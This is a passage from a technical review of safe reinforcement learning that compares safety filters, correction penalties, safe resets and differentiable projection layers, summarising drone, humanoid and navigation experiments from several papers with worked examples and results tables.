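where $p$ measures the correction and the weight $\lambda$ sets its price. In the simplest version, $p$ is 1 whenever the filter intervenes and 0 otherwise. Krasowski and colleagues used a constant penalty of this kind in their benchmark. The other common choice is the squared size of the correction, $p = \|a - \tilde a\|^2$, which gave Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues their best results.

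Suppose the vehicle's limit is 4 m/s and $\lambda = 0.1$. The squared penalty is then 0.1, 0.4 and 2.5 for proposals of 5, 6 and 9 m/s. Action aliasing had given all three the same value, so the critic was flat above 4 m/s. The penalty gives it a slope of −0.4 at 6 m/s and −1 at 9 m/s, so training lowers both proposals.

A constant penalty makes 5, 6 and 9 m/s equally bad. The value drops at 4 m/s but is still flat above it. The penalty therefore mainly helps stochastic policies, because their occasional draws below 4 m/s now differ more in value from the rest.

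The squared penalty has its own weakness: its slope shrinks near the limit, to only −0.02 at 4.1 m/s. If the best speed were 3 m/s, a deterministic policy with a perfect critic would slow towards 4 m/s in ever smaller steps and never reach the speeds at which the reward itself favours slowing further. In practice, exploration noise or a small error in the critic would probably push it below 4 m/s.

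Because later penalties count towards the return, the agent can also learn to avoid states where corrections are likely, for instance by slowing down before it gets close to the limit. Some methods estimate these future penalties with a separate critic. However, the penalty is a single number. On a drone with four motors, it indicates how large the correction was but not which motor commands to change. The agent has to learn that by trial and error, even though the filter has already computed it.

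### How a penalty can change the best policy

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues argue that training with both the filter and the penalty should lead to an optimal safe policy, because an optimal policy would never propose an action that needs correcting. Any policy that relies on corrections could instead propose the filter's output directly. The system would then execute the same actions and earn the same reward, but incur no penalty. The penalty therefore doesn't lower the best achievable return.

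This requires the filter to leave its own output unchanged when the agent proposes it. Projection onto a fixed set meets this requirement, but a multi-step filter may not, because it weighs the present correction against later ones. If the agent proposes the action that such a filter chose last time, the filter may shift it further in the same direction, and the agent is penalised again. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues avoided this problem by training with the single-step version.

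If engineers apply the penalty but leave out the filter, the best policy does change. Suppose the vehicle's reward equals its speed. Without a filter, it earns $u - \lambda(u-4)^2$ above 4 m/s, which is highest at

$$u = 4 + \frac{1}{2\lambda} .$$

A larger weight makes the violation smaller, but no finite weight removes it.

Exploration noise changes the best policy even with the filter in place. Suppose the agent draws its proposed speeds from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 m/s, and training can adjust only the mean. Draws above 4 m/s incur the penalty, while lower draws reduce the agent's speed.

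| Penalty weight | Best speed with the penalty alone | Best mean proposal with filter and noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 m/s | 4.9 m/s |
| 1 | 4.5 m/s | 3.8 m/s |
| 10 | 4.05 m/s | 2.7 m/s |

With a penalty weight of 10, the policy keeps well away from the limit, because its own noise would otherwise trigger penalised corrections. If engineers switch off the noise for deployment, the vehicle drives at 2.7 m/s where 4 m/s would be safe. With a weight of 0.1, the mean proposal itself is unsafe, and the vehicle depends on the filter at almost every step. Reducing the noise during training reduces the loss of speed, but the agent may settle on cautious behaviour before the noise falls.

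A penalty can also fail to deter the agent from triggering interventions. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, consider a filter that may reject every action in some states, for example because the only safe response is an external kill switch. If the agent collects enough reward on the way to such a state, going there can be its best policy under any finite penalty. They therefore require that the agent always have at least one action the filter would accept.

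### Choosing safe starting states

The filter can also help before an episode begins. Simulated training usually starts each episode from a random state, and failure is unavoidable from some of these states. For example, the car that can brake at 5 m/s² might start at a speed between 0 and 20 m/s with a wall up to 40 metres away, both chosen uniformly at random. In a third of these starts, the car cannot stop in time, whatever the policy or filter does.

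A safe reset removes such starts. The program draws a random state and uses the predictive filter to search for a safe plan from there. If no plan exists, it draws again. For the car, this takes 1.5 draws on average with an ideal filter.

A predictive filter with a short horizon will also reject some safe starts. The car's filter with the two-second horizon would reject every start above about 10 m/s, so the agent would never practise at higher speeds. With safe resets, the agent also sees few states it would have to recover from, which matters if engineers later remove the filter.

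### Results on a simulated and a real drone

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested filtering, correction penalties and safe resets on the Crazyflie quadrotor, alone and in every combination. They trained the policies with PPO and stored the proposed actions. The simulated drone had twelve state variables and was controlled by four rotor thrusts. It had to fly a figure-eight in five seconds while staying inside position limits 5 per cent smaller than the path, so it could not track the path perfectly without violating them. The task also limited speed, tilt and rotation.

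The reward at each step was $\exp(-2\|\text{position error}\|^2)$, which is 1 for perfect tracking, so the highest possible return over a 250-step flight was 250. Every policy flew from the same 100 safe starting states, and each method had five training runs. The filter planned 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds, ahead. Its model was very accurate. When random actions were executed from random states to find the error bound, the next state differed from the prediction by at most 0.0205, as a distance in the combined state space.

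Filtering reduced constraint violations in training to almost zero, especially when combined with safe resets. Safe resets made learning much faster and raised the final return. Penalising corrections reduced violations, made the control inputs smoother and increased the return, though the benefit depended on the penalty's weight. Combining all three gave the highest return, the fastest learning and the fewest violations in training.

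They then compared this combination, "safe" training, with standard training. They tried four correction weights in safe training and four penalties for constraint violations in standard training. Standard training used no filter, but in the final test they flew every policy both with and without one. The table gives means and spreads.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps with a violation | Input rate of change | Time per training step |
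|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no penalty | 200.2 ± 17.1 | 222.1 ± 13.7 | 82.8% | 16.4 | 2.3 ms |
| Standard, penalty 0.01 | 208.3 ± 15.5 | 229.0 ± 10.1 | 78.0% | 10.0 | 2.7 ms |
| Standard, penalty 0.1 | 210.3 ± 14.4 | 222.2 ± 10.9 | 67.0% | 4.7 | 2.8 ms |
| Standard, penalty 1 | 199.1 ± 15.6 | 206.8 ± 14.6 | 74.5% | 3.2 | 2.8 ms |
| Safe, weight 0.1 | 212.6 ± 13.8 | 11.2 ± 15.7 | 0.23% | 9.4 | 14.6 ms |
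| Safe, weight 1 | 214.1 ± 14.0 | 31.2 ± 44.8 | 0.22% | 7.5 | 11.6 ms |
| Safe, weight 10 | 210.7 ± 14.0 | 210.7 ± 50.0 | 0.22% | 3.8 | 13.5 ms |
| Safe, weight 100 | 202.4 ± 13.4 | 202.3 ± 19.1 | 0.22% | 3.0 | 12.6 ms |

When the filter was active during testing, safe training with weight 1 had the highest return. It beat unpenalised standard training by 13.9 points (7 per cent), but beat standard training with the best violation penalty by only 3.8 points (2 per cent). The spreads are about 14 points and overlap heavily, so this is weak evidence that safe training produces a better final controller. A well-chosen violation penalty recovers most of the benefit without a filter during training.

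The evidence on training is much stronger. Standard training broke a constraint in at least two thirds of its steps, which would be unacceptable on a physical drone, while safe training did so in about one step in 450. The remaining violations occurred because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues softened the constraints, letting the filter exceed the state limits for a large penalty so that it could always find a plan. This improved training but weakened the formal guarantee. The filtered test flights had no violations.

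Safe training with weight 1 also needed fewer steps than unpenalised standard training: a tenth as many to reach 80 per cent of its final return, and 40 per cent as many to reach a return of 200. But each step took five times as long because the filter had to solve an optimisation problem. Safe training would therefore have taken about half the time to reach 80 per cent, but about twice the time to reach 200. Needing fewer steps helps most where steps are slow or expensive, as on a real machine. The advantage over penalised training was smaller: with weight 10, safe training needed a seventh as many steps as the fastest penalised baseline to reach 80 per cent of its final return, and about 56 per cent as many to reach 200.

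Raising the penalty weight from 0.1 to 100 also reduced the input rate of change from 9.4 to 3.0, which indicates less chattering. The return peaked at weight 1 and was about 12 points lower at weight 100. This drop is consistent with a heavily penalised policy avoiding the boundary even where flying close to it would be safe and useful.

The policies for the real flights were trained in a simulator that included the Crazyflie's own software, random variations in the dynamics, and noise. The drone had to fly a figure-eight twice in 15 seconds, again with position limits inside the path. The filter used a simpler linear model with six state variables and planned ten steps ahead at 25 steps per second. The highest possible return was 375, one per step. Each entry for return and input rate is the average of five real flights, while the violations are from training in the simulator.

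| Training | Return | Input rate of change | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no penalty | 263.5 ± 7.7 | 237.3 | 47.7% |
| Standard, penalty 1 | 311.7 ± 4.4 | 143.8 | 14.3% |
| Safe, weight 0.1 | 314.2 ± 9.7 | 234.8 | 11.9% |
| Safe, weight 1 | 316.1 ± 1.4 | 199.9 | 6.3% |
| Safe, weight 10 | 305.5 ± 0.8 | 154.0 | 2.7% |

Again, the improvement is large over unpenalised training (20 per cent at weight 1) but small over penalised training (1.4 per cent). The penalised baseline also flew more smoothly than any of the safe policies. Safe training steps took only 14 per cent longer than standard ones here, because the detailed simulator was already slow.

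The error bound is a serious weakness of the real experiment. The largest measured model error was 0.1267, six times the figure for the simulated drone. Because there were many outliers, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues instead set the bound to the mean error plus three standard deviations, which gave 0.0515. The largest error they had measured was nearly two and a half times this bound. The smaller bound may have helped the drone fly well, but it means that the filter's safety theorem doesn't apply.

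### What happens when the filter is gone

The policy trained at weight 1 performed best with the filter but depended on it heavily. Its return fell from 214.1 to 31.2 when the filter was removed. At weight 10, the average return stayed at 210.7, but the spread grew from 14 to 50, which suggests that some flights went badly wrong. At weight 100, both the average and the spread were more stable.

Weight 1 was probably too low because corrections are small in the action's own units. A correction of 0.1 in one input incurs a penalty of 0.01 at weight 1 and 0.1 at weight 10, compared with a reward of up to 1 per step. If small corrections are enough to keep the drone in the air, a light penalty gives the agent little incentive to learn to fly without them. A weight that works for one task or robot may therefore be far too low for another.

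Without the filter, every policy violated constraints, even with the heaviest penalty, though violations became less frequent as the penalty weight increased. The path itself leads outside the permitted region, so following it earns reward for some violations, and a stable return is therefore not evidence of safety. The standard policies scored higher without the filter than with it because nothing stopped them from following the path across the limits.

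Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) studied this dependence more broadly in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 agents with PPO and SAC, using ten random seeds for each set-up, and tested every agent with and without its filter. An agent counts as dependent if its return and success rate fall sharply without the filter. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions, where approaching too fast is unsafe. The filters were overrides and projections, and some agents received a constant penalty for each intervention.

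For PPO agents with an override filter that simulates its backup controller, the success rates were as follows.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% |

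On the pendulum, the filter made no difference to the finished policies. In two-dimensional docking, agents became dependent on the filter with or without the penalty, while in three dimensions the penalised agents did equally well without the filter. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training behind a filter always carries a risk of dependence, and that whether an agent becomes dependent is partly due to its random seed. A penalty made dependence less likely, but they left the effect of its size to later work. Their penalty in the docking tasks was small, at 0.001 per intervention compared with 1 for a successful docking.

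For agents that must run without a filter, their most effective set-up also trained without one and penalised only actual violations. Where training must also be safe, they recommend using the filter and penalising its interventions. For this purpose, they found that overrides with a precomputed safe set worked better than projection. They attribute this to exploration, since an override doesn't intervene until the last moment and the agent can gather more varied data.

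### Combining a filter with a barrier reward

Engineers sometimes want a policy that works without its filter. A humanoid robot has little computing power to spare, and its estimate of its own position is noisy, so a filter may act on wrong information. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) therefore filters the agent's actions only during training in simulation, and adds a stronger penalty meant to teach the agent the filter's rule.

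Their filter is a control barrier function for a point that moves at the commanded velocity. With a single constraint, the closest safe action has the explicit formula given earlier, so thousands of simulated robots can train in parallel without solving an optimisation problem. Let $\psi$ again be the amount by which a proposal satisfies the barrier condition, negative if it breaks it. The reward then includes

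$$r_{\text{cbf}} = \min(\psi, 0) + \exp\left(-\frac{\|a - \tilde a\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right) - 1 .$$

Both terms are zero for a safe proposal. For the vehicle two metres from its limit, $\psi = 4 - u$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the terms add up to about −2, −3 and −6 for proposals of 5, 6 and 9 m/s. The first term keeps the same slope however close the proposal is to the limit, unlike a squared penalty, whose slope shrinks to zero there. The second changes quickly near the limit and levels off at −1, so it has little effect on proposals that are far too fast.

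Yang and colleagues also prove a bound for the time steps of a simulator. If the permitted rate is $\alpha h$ and each step lasts $\Delta t$, a filtered point satisfies

$$h_k \ge (1 - \alpha \Delta t)^k h_0 - \frac{\mu(\Delta t)}{\alpha\,\Delta t} ,$$

where $\mu$ accounts for the curvature of $h$ within a step. The last term vanishes as the steps get shorter. For the vehicle, $h$ is a straight-line distance, so $\mu$ is zero and the bound reduces to the familiar factor of 0.8 per step. The result assumes that the point stays in a bounded region and moves exactly as commanded. It applies to filtered motion during training and gives no guarantee for a policy that runs alone.

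They compared four ways of training on a navigation task, in which a point had to reach a goal without hitting randomly placed obstacles or walls. Each policy ran in 1,000 random test environments.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Barrier reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

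A policy trained behind a hidden filter did worse when run without it than a policy trained with no filter. It had presumably learned to head straight for the goal and rely on the filter to avoid obstacles. Adding the barrier reward removed most of that dependence. But training with the barrier reward and no filter worked almost as well, and a difference of 0.8 percentage points over 1,000 environments could easily be chance. On this evidence, the reward accounts for nearly all of what the policy learned about obstacles.

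The filter did prevent collisions during training and make learning faster. It may also have made the policy more robust. When Yang and colleagues trained with random disturbances to the motion, then tested with them but without a filter, the success rate was 91.7 per cent for the policy trained with both the filter and the reward, and 87.6 per cent for the one trained with the reward alone. They give no spread across training runs, so it is hard to say how reliable this difference is.

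*Learning When to Act* (2026) removed the filter from the training of agents that choose both a control input and how long to hold it. The agents were also rewarded for bringing the system closer to its target, but this did not make up for the missing filter. Without it, they needed 1.27 to 1.84 times as many control steps per episode. This comparison measured efficiency, not collisions.

Yang and colleagues then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to avoid obstacles and climb stairs. For obstacle avoidance, the filter treated the robot as a point moving on a plane. For stairs, it modelled only the swinging foot and its distance from the next riser. The policy controlled twelve leg joints 50 times a second. On the real robot, the policy ran without a filter and steered around obstacles even when the operator's command would have led to a collision. The robot also climbed stairs indoors and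 outdoors, including stairs 30 centimetres high, where it caught its feet and stumbled when using a policy trained without the barrier terms.

These tests show that a policy can carry some of the filter's behaviour over to a real and much more complicated machine. Yang and colleagues report no failure rate for the robot, so the tests give little indication of how often the policy would fail. The training for stairs also changed the reward for foot clearance and penalised force on the swinging foot, so the barrier terms may not be responsible for the whole improvement.

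### Fading the filter out

Another approach is to weaken the filter gradually, so that the agent encounters danger before it has to act without the filter. *Guided by Guardrails* (Guerrier, Soma and colleagues, 2025) compared this with filtering and with a reward penalty. A simulated robot drove at 0.2 m/s in a square arena 1.5 metres wide and had to reach a goal without touching the single obstacle in the arena. The agent controlled only the turning rate, while the filter could also change the speed. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the goal, which ended the episode. It lost 10 points at every step in which it touched the obstacle, and the episode continued.

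This makes the penalty for collisions very large. The robot and the obstacle each have a radius of 0.2 metres, so driving straight through the middle would keep them in contact for about 40 steps and lose 400 points. A plain SAC agent earned almost no reward and never learned to reach the goal, and it still failed to reach it when the filter protected it in the final test.

Guerrier and colleagues trained three variants over ten random seeds:

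- CBF Filter corrected the agent's actions near the obstacle and left the reward unchanged.
- CBF Reward let the agent act freely but penalised any difference between its action and the one that the filter would have chosen.
- CBF Decay executed a weighted average of the two actions, with the filter's share falling to zero by the end of training.

CBF Filter learned to reach the goal within about a million steps, but it clearly depended on its filter to avoid the obstacle. Without the filter, it drove straight through. Its critic assigned high values to positions inside the obstacle when the robot faced the goal. The filter had kept the robot out of that region during training, so the critic had no data from there and apparently extrapolated from the high values near the goal.

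CBF Reward learned neither to reach the goal nor to avoid the obstacle. The barrier reward in CBF-RL achieved 91.9 per cent success, but on a quite different task, in which the agent earned reward as it progressed towards the goal. Here it earned nothing until it arrived. A penalty can discourage the agent from entering unsafe areas, but it doesn't help it find a distant goal. The training algorithms and penalties also differed, so the experiments don't isolate one cause.

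CBF Decay eventually earned the maximum return with and without the filter. It first learned to reach the goal, and at that stage its critic looked much like CBF Filter's. As the filter's influence declined, the agent collided with the obstacle, and the critic learned low values for the area around it. The agent also learned to drive out of the obstacle region after a collision. Policies from all three variants behaved similarly in simulation and on a real four-wheeled robot, although the real test used only one policy per method and ten starting positions.

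With fading, training is no longer safe. If the agent proposes 9 m/s and the filter would allow 4 m/s, an equal mixture of the two is 6.5 m/s, which breaks the limit. Giving the agent's action any weight in the mixture removes the safety guarantee. Collisions do no harm in a simulator, and the agent learns from them, but on a physical robot they are what the filter is meant to prevent.

### What remains of the guarantee

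Without a filter, safety depends entirely on what the policy has learned. In the CBF-RL navigation task, removing the filter raised the failure rate of the best policy from 1 to 7.3 per cent. If a policy passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and that bound applies only to conditions like those in the tests.

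A weaker guarantee is possible if the penalty takes a particular form. In the algorithm of Wagener and colleagues, called SAILR, a backup policy takes over whenever a proposal is too risky compared with what the backup would do. From the agent's point of view, the episode ends there with a reward of −1. The agent therefore cannot earn anything through the filter's help. In the cleanest case, where the filter's risk estimates are exact and it accepts nothing riskier than the backup, the finished policy running alone satisfies

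$$\Pr[\text{unsafe}] \le \Pr[\text{unsafe under the backup}] + \frac{\varepsilon}{R} ,$$

where $R$ is the size of the penalty, $\varepsilon$ is how far the policy's return falls short of the best possible in the penalised problem, and the probabilities give less weight to distant times.

The catch is in $\varepsilon$. Suppose the reward is at most 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, so that returns can reach 100. A policy within one point of the best has $\varepsilon = 1$, which most engineers would consider excellent training. With $R = 1$, the bound then exceeds 100 per cent and says nothing. With $R = 100$, the added risk is at most one percentage point. The larger penalty also weakens the guarantee on performance. The policy's shortfall compared with any other policy is at most

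$$\left(R + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right) P + \varepsilon ,$$

where $P$ is the probability that the other policy would have triggered the filter. Raising $R$ from 1 to 100 increases the factor in front of $P$ from 101 to 200. That is a modest price if good behaviour rarely comes near the filter, but a high one in a task such as racing. In either case, engineers cannot measure $\varepsilon$ directly, because they don't know the best possible return.

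Other researchers keep the filter at deployment. *Turning Safety into Competence* uses the same filter in training and deployment, and treats this as critical to its method. Its policies compete against opponents, and an unnecessary override can make them lose, so they learn to avoid such overrides from the task reward alone. *FAITH* also keeps its filter at deployment. If a system can run its filter all the time, the policy's dependence on it is harmless as long as the filter works and stays the same.

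## Building the filter into the policy

If a filter will run for as long as the system does, engineers can make it part of the policy. The network proposes an action, the projection turns it into a safe one, and training adjusts the network according to the safe action. This gives the agent access to the filter's derivative, so it doesn't have to infer the filter's effect from rewards alone. For an unsafe proposal, however, the derivative is zero in the direction that leads back to the safe action set, which limits how much this helps.

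### The projection as the last layer

With the filter $\phi$ as its last layer, a deterministic policy outputs $\tilde a = \phi(s, \pi_\theta(s))$. The critic $q(s,\tilde a)$ evaluates executed actions only, so it describes the original system and never has to estimate the value of an unsafe action. By the chain rule, the policy gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\; \nabla_a \phi(s,a)\; \nabla_{\tilde a}\, q(s,\tilde a)\big] .$$

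The factor on the right is the critic's slope, which gives the direction in which the executed action should move. The middle factor is the filter's Jacobian, a matrix that converts this direction into a change in the proposed action. The factor on the left converts that change into an update to the network parameters.

The Jacobian has a simple form when the filter enforces one linear constraint, $n^\top \tilde a \le b$. The closest safe action to an unsafe proposal lies straight back along $n$, so $\tilde a = a - kn$ for some number $k$. This action is on the boundary, where $n^\top \tilde a = b$, which gives $k = (n^\top a - b)/\|n\|^2$ and

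$$\phi(a) = a - \frac{n^\top a - b}{\|n\|^2}\, n .$$

Differentiating with respect to $a$ gives

$$\nabla_a \phi = I - \frac{n n^\top}{\|n\|^2} .$$

For a safe proposal, the filter changes nothing and the Jacobian is the identity matrix $I$.

With many constraints there is usually no formula for the projection, but an algorithm can still differentiate it. The proposal, the executed action and the constraint multipliers satisfy a known system of equations at the solution. The implicit function theorem turns this system into linear equations for the Jacobian. Markgraf and colleagues automate this with the software library cvxpylayers. Emam and colleagues differentiate through a barrier-function filter in the same way.

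### The zero-gradient problem

Take again the drone that may approach a wall at no more than 4 m/s. Its policy proposes 6 m/s forwards and 2 m/s sideways, or $(6, 2)$, and the filter executes $(4, 2)$. Here $n = (1, 0)$ and $b = 4$, so the Jacobian is

$$\nabla_a \phi = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Suppose the drone's return is $-(\tilde a_1 - 3)^2 - \tilde a_2^2$, which is highest at 3 m/s forwards with no sideways motion. The critic's slope at $(4, 2)$ is $(-2, -4)$, so lowering either speed would raise the return. Multiplying this slope by the Jacobian gives $(0, -4)$. Training therefore removes the sideways motion, but the policy still proposes 6 m/s forwards, so the drone keeps flying at 4 m/s.

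The same thing happens for any linear constraint, because the Jacobian maps $n$ to zero. The policy can still learn along the boundary, but not across it. Later papers call this loss of gradient the zero-gradient problem, and Markgraf and colleagues credit Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) with the analysis that shows it. In a corner where two constraints are active, a policy with two action components gets no gradient. When Markgraf and colleagues updated a policy for a single state of a navigation task, it moved along the boundary and then got stuck in such a corner.

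A curved boundary also slows learning along the boundary. If the drone's total speed must not exceed 4 m/s, the projection shortens the proposal to that length, and

$$\nabla_a \phi = \frac{4}{\|a\|}\left(I - \frac{a a^\top}{\|a\|^2}\right) .$$

A policy that proposes 16 m/s then changes its direction of flight in response to only a quarter of the critic's slope.

Action aliasing causes both the zero gradient and the hidden filter's flat critic. A critic of the filtered environment, $q_\phi$, satisfies $q_\phi(s,a) = q(s,\phi(s,a))$. Differentiating this equation gives the product of Jacobian and slope above, so if both critics were perfect, a deterministic policy would get the same gradient whether engineers hid the filter or differentiated through it. In practice, errors in a hidden filter's critic may leave a slope that leads the policy back to safe actions, whereas differentiating through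 the filter always gives exactly zero.

Penalizing corrections in the reward doesn't solve the problem here. The penalty changes the critic's gradient, but the Jacobian still multiplies the component of that gradient perpendicular to the boundary by zero.

### Where the two arrangements are equivalent

Markgraf and colleagues prove that hiding the filter and building it into the policy lead to the same best achievable return. For a given set of network parameters, both arrangements produce the same chain of proposal, executed action, next state and reward, and therefore the same expected return. They differ only in whether the filter counts as part of the environment or the policy. Conversely, every safe policy has a counterpart behind the hidden filter, because the filter maps at least one proposal to each safe action. This agrees with the theorem of Oh and colleagues. Neither result establishes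 how quickly training reaches the best return, or whether it does.

For some algorithms with stochastic policies, the equivalence extends much further. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad proved that the update can use the probability density of the proposed action instead of the executed one and still be right on average. This avoids a difficulty with projection, which can leave the executed action with no ordinary probability density to differentiate. For example, if a policy draws speeds from a normal distribution with a mean of 6 m/s and a standard deviation of 1 m/s, and the filter limits speed to 4 m/s, about 98 per cent of the executed speeds are exactly 4 m/s.

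What remains is the score $\Psi$, which measures how good the action was. Advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard algorithm for stochastic policies, learns only the value $v(s)$ of each state and builds its score from terms of the form

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma v(s_{t+1}) - v(s_t) .$$

This formula contains a reward and two states but no action, so it gives the same value whether the algorithm treats $a$ or $\tilde a$ as the agent's choice. With the same starting parameters and random draws, every update is therefore identical, and building the filter into the policy adds computation without changing the trained policy. Markgraf and colleagues restrict the proof to algorithms that follow directly from the policy gradient theorem, which excludes PPO and SAC.

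### Distance losses and penalty critics

For deterministic policies, the usual remedy is to add a term that pulls the proposal towards the safe action set. Training then minimises a distance loss,

$$d = w\,\|a - \tilde a\|^2 ,$$

alongside its main objective. At a proposal of $(6, 0)$, the drone's critic has no effect on the forward speed, but the distance loss has a slope of $4w$ and lowers the proposal towards 4 m/s. It also vanishes there, so it cannot take the drone to 3 m/s. Markgraf and colleagues make this point in general: the loss can push a proposal to the boundary of the safe set but not into its interior.

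If the safe action set is convex, an algorithm can compute the gradient of the distance loss $d$ from the correction alone, without differentiating through the filter. The gradient is $2w(a - \tilde a)$, the same as if the executed action $\tilde a$ were a constant.

Another limitation is that the loss considers only the present correction, whereas a reward penalty also gives the agent a reason to avoid later ones. Markgraf and colleagues therefore propose a penalty critic, a second network that estimates the total of present and future penalties. It learns from

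$$q_{\text{pen}}(s,a) \leftarrow w\,\|a - \tilde a\|^2 + \gamma\, q_{\text{pen}}(s', \pi(s')) ,$$

and the policy update becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta\, \nabla_a \phi\, \nabla_{\tilde a} q\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta\, \nabla_a q_{\text{pen}}\big] .$$

The second term contains no Jacobian because the penalty critic evaluates the proposed action directly. The critic's slope can also remain nonzero inside the safe action set, since a safe proposal may still lead to corrections later. In a single-state example, a policy trained with the penalty critic reached the interior of the safe action set, while one trained with the distance loss stopped at the boundary.

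### Results on four tasks

Markgraf and colleagues compared these methods on four simulated tasks. One was to balance a pendulum, and another was to stabilise a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. In the navigation task, a point had to reach a goal past three obstacles, at least one of which was always in its way. The energy task was to run a building's battery and heat pump for a day, keeping the indoor temperature near its target at low cost.

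They trained deterministic policies with TD3, an off-policy algorithm that learns a critic for actions. They trained each method seven times and tested each run with ten random seeds. For the weight $w$, they tried 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 without further tuning. The table gives mean returns for the best of these weights, and values closer to zero are better. The last column gives the computation time for the three methods with a built-in filter, relative to a hidden filter.

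| Task | Hidden filter | Hidden filter, penalty | Built-in filter | Built-in, distance loss | Built-in, penalty critic | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 | 5.5–6.0 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 | 9.0–12.0 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 | 3.6–3.7 |
| Energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 | 12.3–12.5 |

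Differentiating through the filter without a remedy gave a slightly better return than the hidden filter on the pendulum but a clearly worse one on the other three tasks. Several of these training runs failed to converge. With a remedy, the built-in filter did much better. In Markgraf and colleagues' statistical tests, the better of its two variants matched or beat the penalised hidden filter on every task.

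The advantage is smaller than the table suggests. On the pendulum and energy tasks, every penalty weight made the hidden filter worse, so the built-in filter should be compared with the plain hidden filter there. The built-in filter still had a higher mean return, but the spreads overlap (−7.5 ± 5.7 against −11.5 ± 7.2 on the pendulum). On the quadrotor, it took nine times as long as the penalised hidden filter and performed no better. Picking the best weight from the final results also favours methods whose results depend heavily on the weight. The distance loss depended little on it on the pendulum, where its return stayed between −8.1 and −8.8 at all four weights, while the reward penalty's return fell to −45.5 at the largest.

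The better remedy seems to depend on where the best actions are. Stabilising a pendulum or quadrotor means staying near a balanced position that is also safe, so reaching the interior of the safe set helps, and the penalty critic did better. In the navigation task, the shortest path runs along the edge of an obstacle, and the distance loss was enough.

On the pendulum, quadrotor and energy tasks, policies with a built-in filter also relied on it more than those trained with a penalised hidden filter. On the quadrotor at weight 2, the filter corrected about 46 actions per test episode for the penalised hidden-filter policy, compared with 135 for the built-in filter policy with a penalty critic and 193 for the one with a distance loss. The navigation task showed the opposite pattern, with 80 to 97 corrections per episode for the penalised hidden-filter policies, depending on the weight, but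 only 39 to 50 for policies with a built-in filter and a remedy.

The experiments with stochastic policies used A2C. When no remedy was applied, the hidden and built-in filters gave identical results, as the proof requires. The remedies varied widely in effect. On the pendulum, the distance loss raised the return from −177.1 to −7.1, while the reward penalty reached −24.6 at best. On the navigation task, plain A2C scored −19.5, better than any TD3 variant, and every remedy lowered that score.

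For the distance loss on the energy task, the reported returns and spreads for TD3 and A2C are identical to the last digit at all four weights, which suggests a copying error. The penalty critic had the best TD3 return on that task, so the main comparison doesn't depend on these numbers.

The extra computation comes from finding the Jacobian at each update, and grows with the difficulty of the projection. The filter only has to check whether an action lies in a given set in the navigation task, but in the other three tasks it must check that a whole set of possible next states fits inside the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues expect faster solvers to narrow the gap. Until then, an engineer with a fast simulator could use a hidden filter and train for several times as many steps in the same time.

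### Smooth composition with a backup controller

Projection makes the executed action insensitive to part of the proposal, and an override makes it insensitive to all of it. AutoSafe, which Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, propose as a remedy, mixes the proposal with a backup action instead:

$$\tilde a = (1 - \lambda(s))\,a + \lambda(s)\,\pi_b(s) .$$

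The Jacobian is $(1-\lambda)I$, which shrinks the critic's slope equally in all directions. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a slope of $(-2, -4)$ becomes $(-1.2, -2.4)$, so the drone can learn to slow down as well as to stop drifting sideways. Mixing also makes exploration more cautious near danger, because it multiplies the variance of the executed action by $(1-\lambda)^2$.

The weight $\lambda$ depends on a safety margin $m$, scaled to be 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at its boundary:

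$$\lambda = \frac{e^{p(1-m)} - 1}{e^{p} - 1} .$$

The number $p$ sets how late the backup controller gains influence. At half the full margin, its share is 38 per cent with $p = 1$ and under 1 per cent with $p = 10$. A small part of the network computes $p$ for each state, and training adjusts this part together with the policy to increase the return.

Safety in AutoSafe comes from a hard trigger that sets $\lambda$ to 1 when the margin is used up. The backup controller then acts alone, and the gradient is zero again. The mixture itself does not guarantee safety, and the same is true of the fading filter of Guerrier and colleagues. AutoSafe is therefore an ordinary override preceded by a gradual transition, and it relies on a simplified model as much as any other override does. In the experiments, engineers used such a model to compute a linear backup controller and an ellipsoidal safe region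 in advance.

Cao and colleagues tested AutoSafe on four simulated tasks, using SAC as the learning algorithm and five random seeds. The table compares AutoSafe with SAC alone, the same backup controller used as a plain override, and a projection-based barrier filter. Each entry gives the mean return before the slash and the number of safety violations after it.

| Task | SAC, no filter | Override | Barrier filter | AutoSafe |
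|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 478.6 / 74 | 384.5 / 0 | 448.2 / 44 | 477.7 / 0 |
| Glucose control | −155.0 / 24 | −124.0 / 0 | −143.4 / 13 | −131.2 / 0 |
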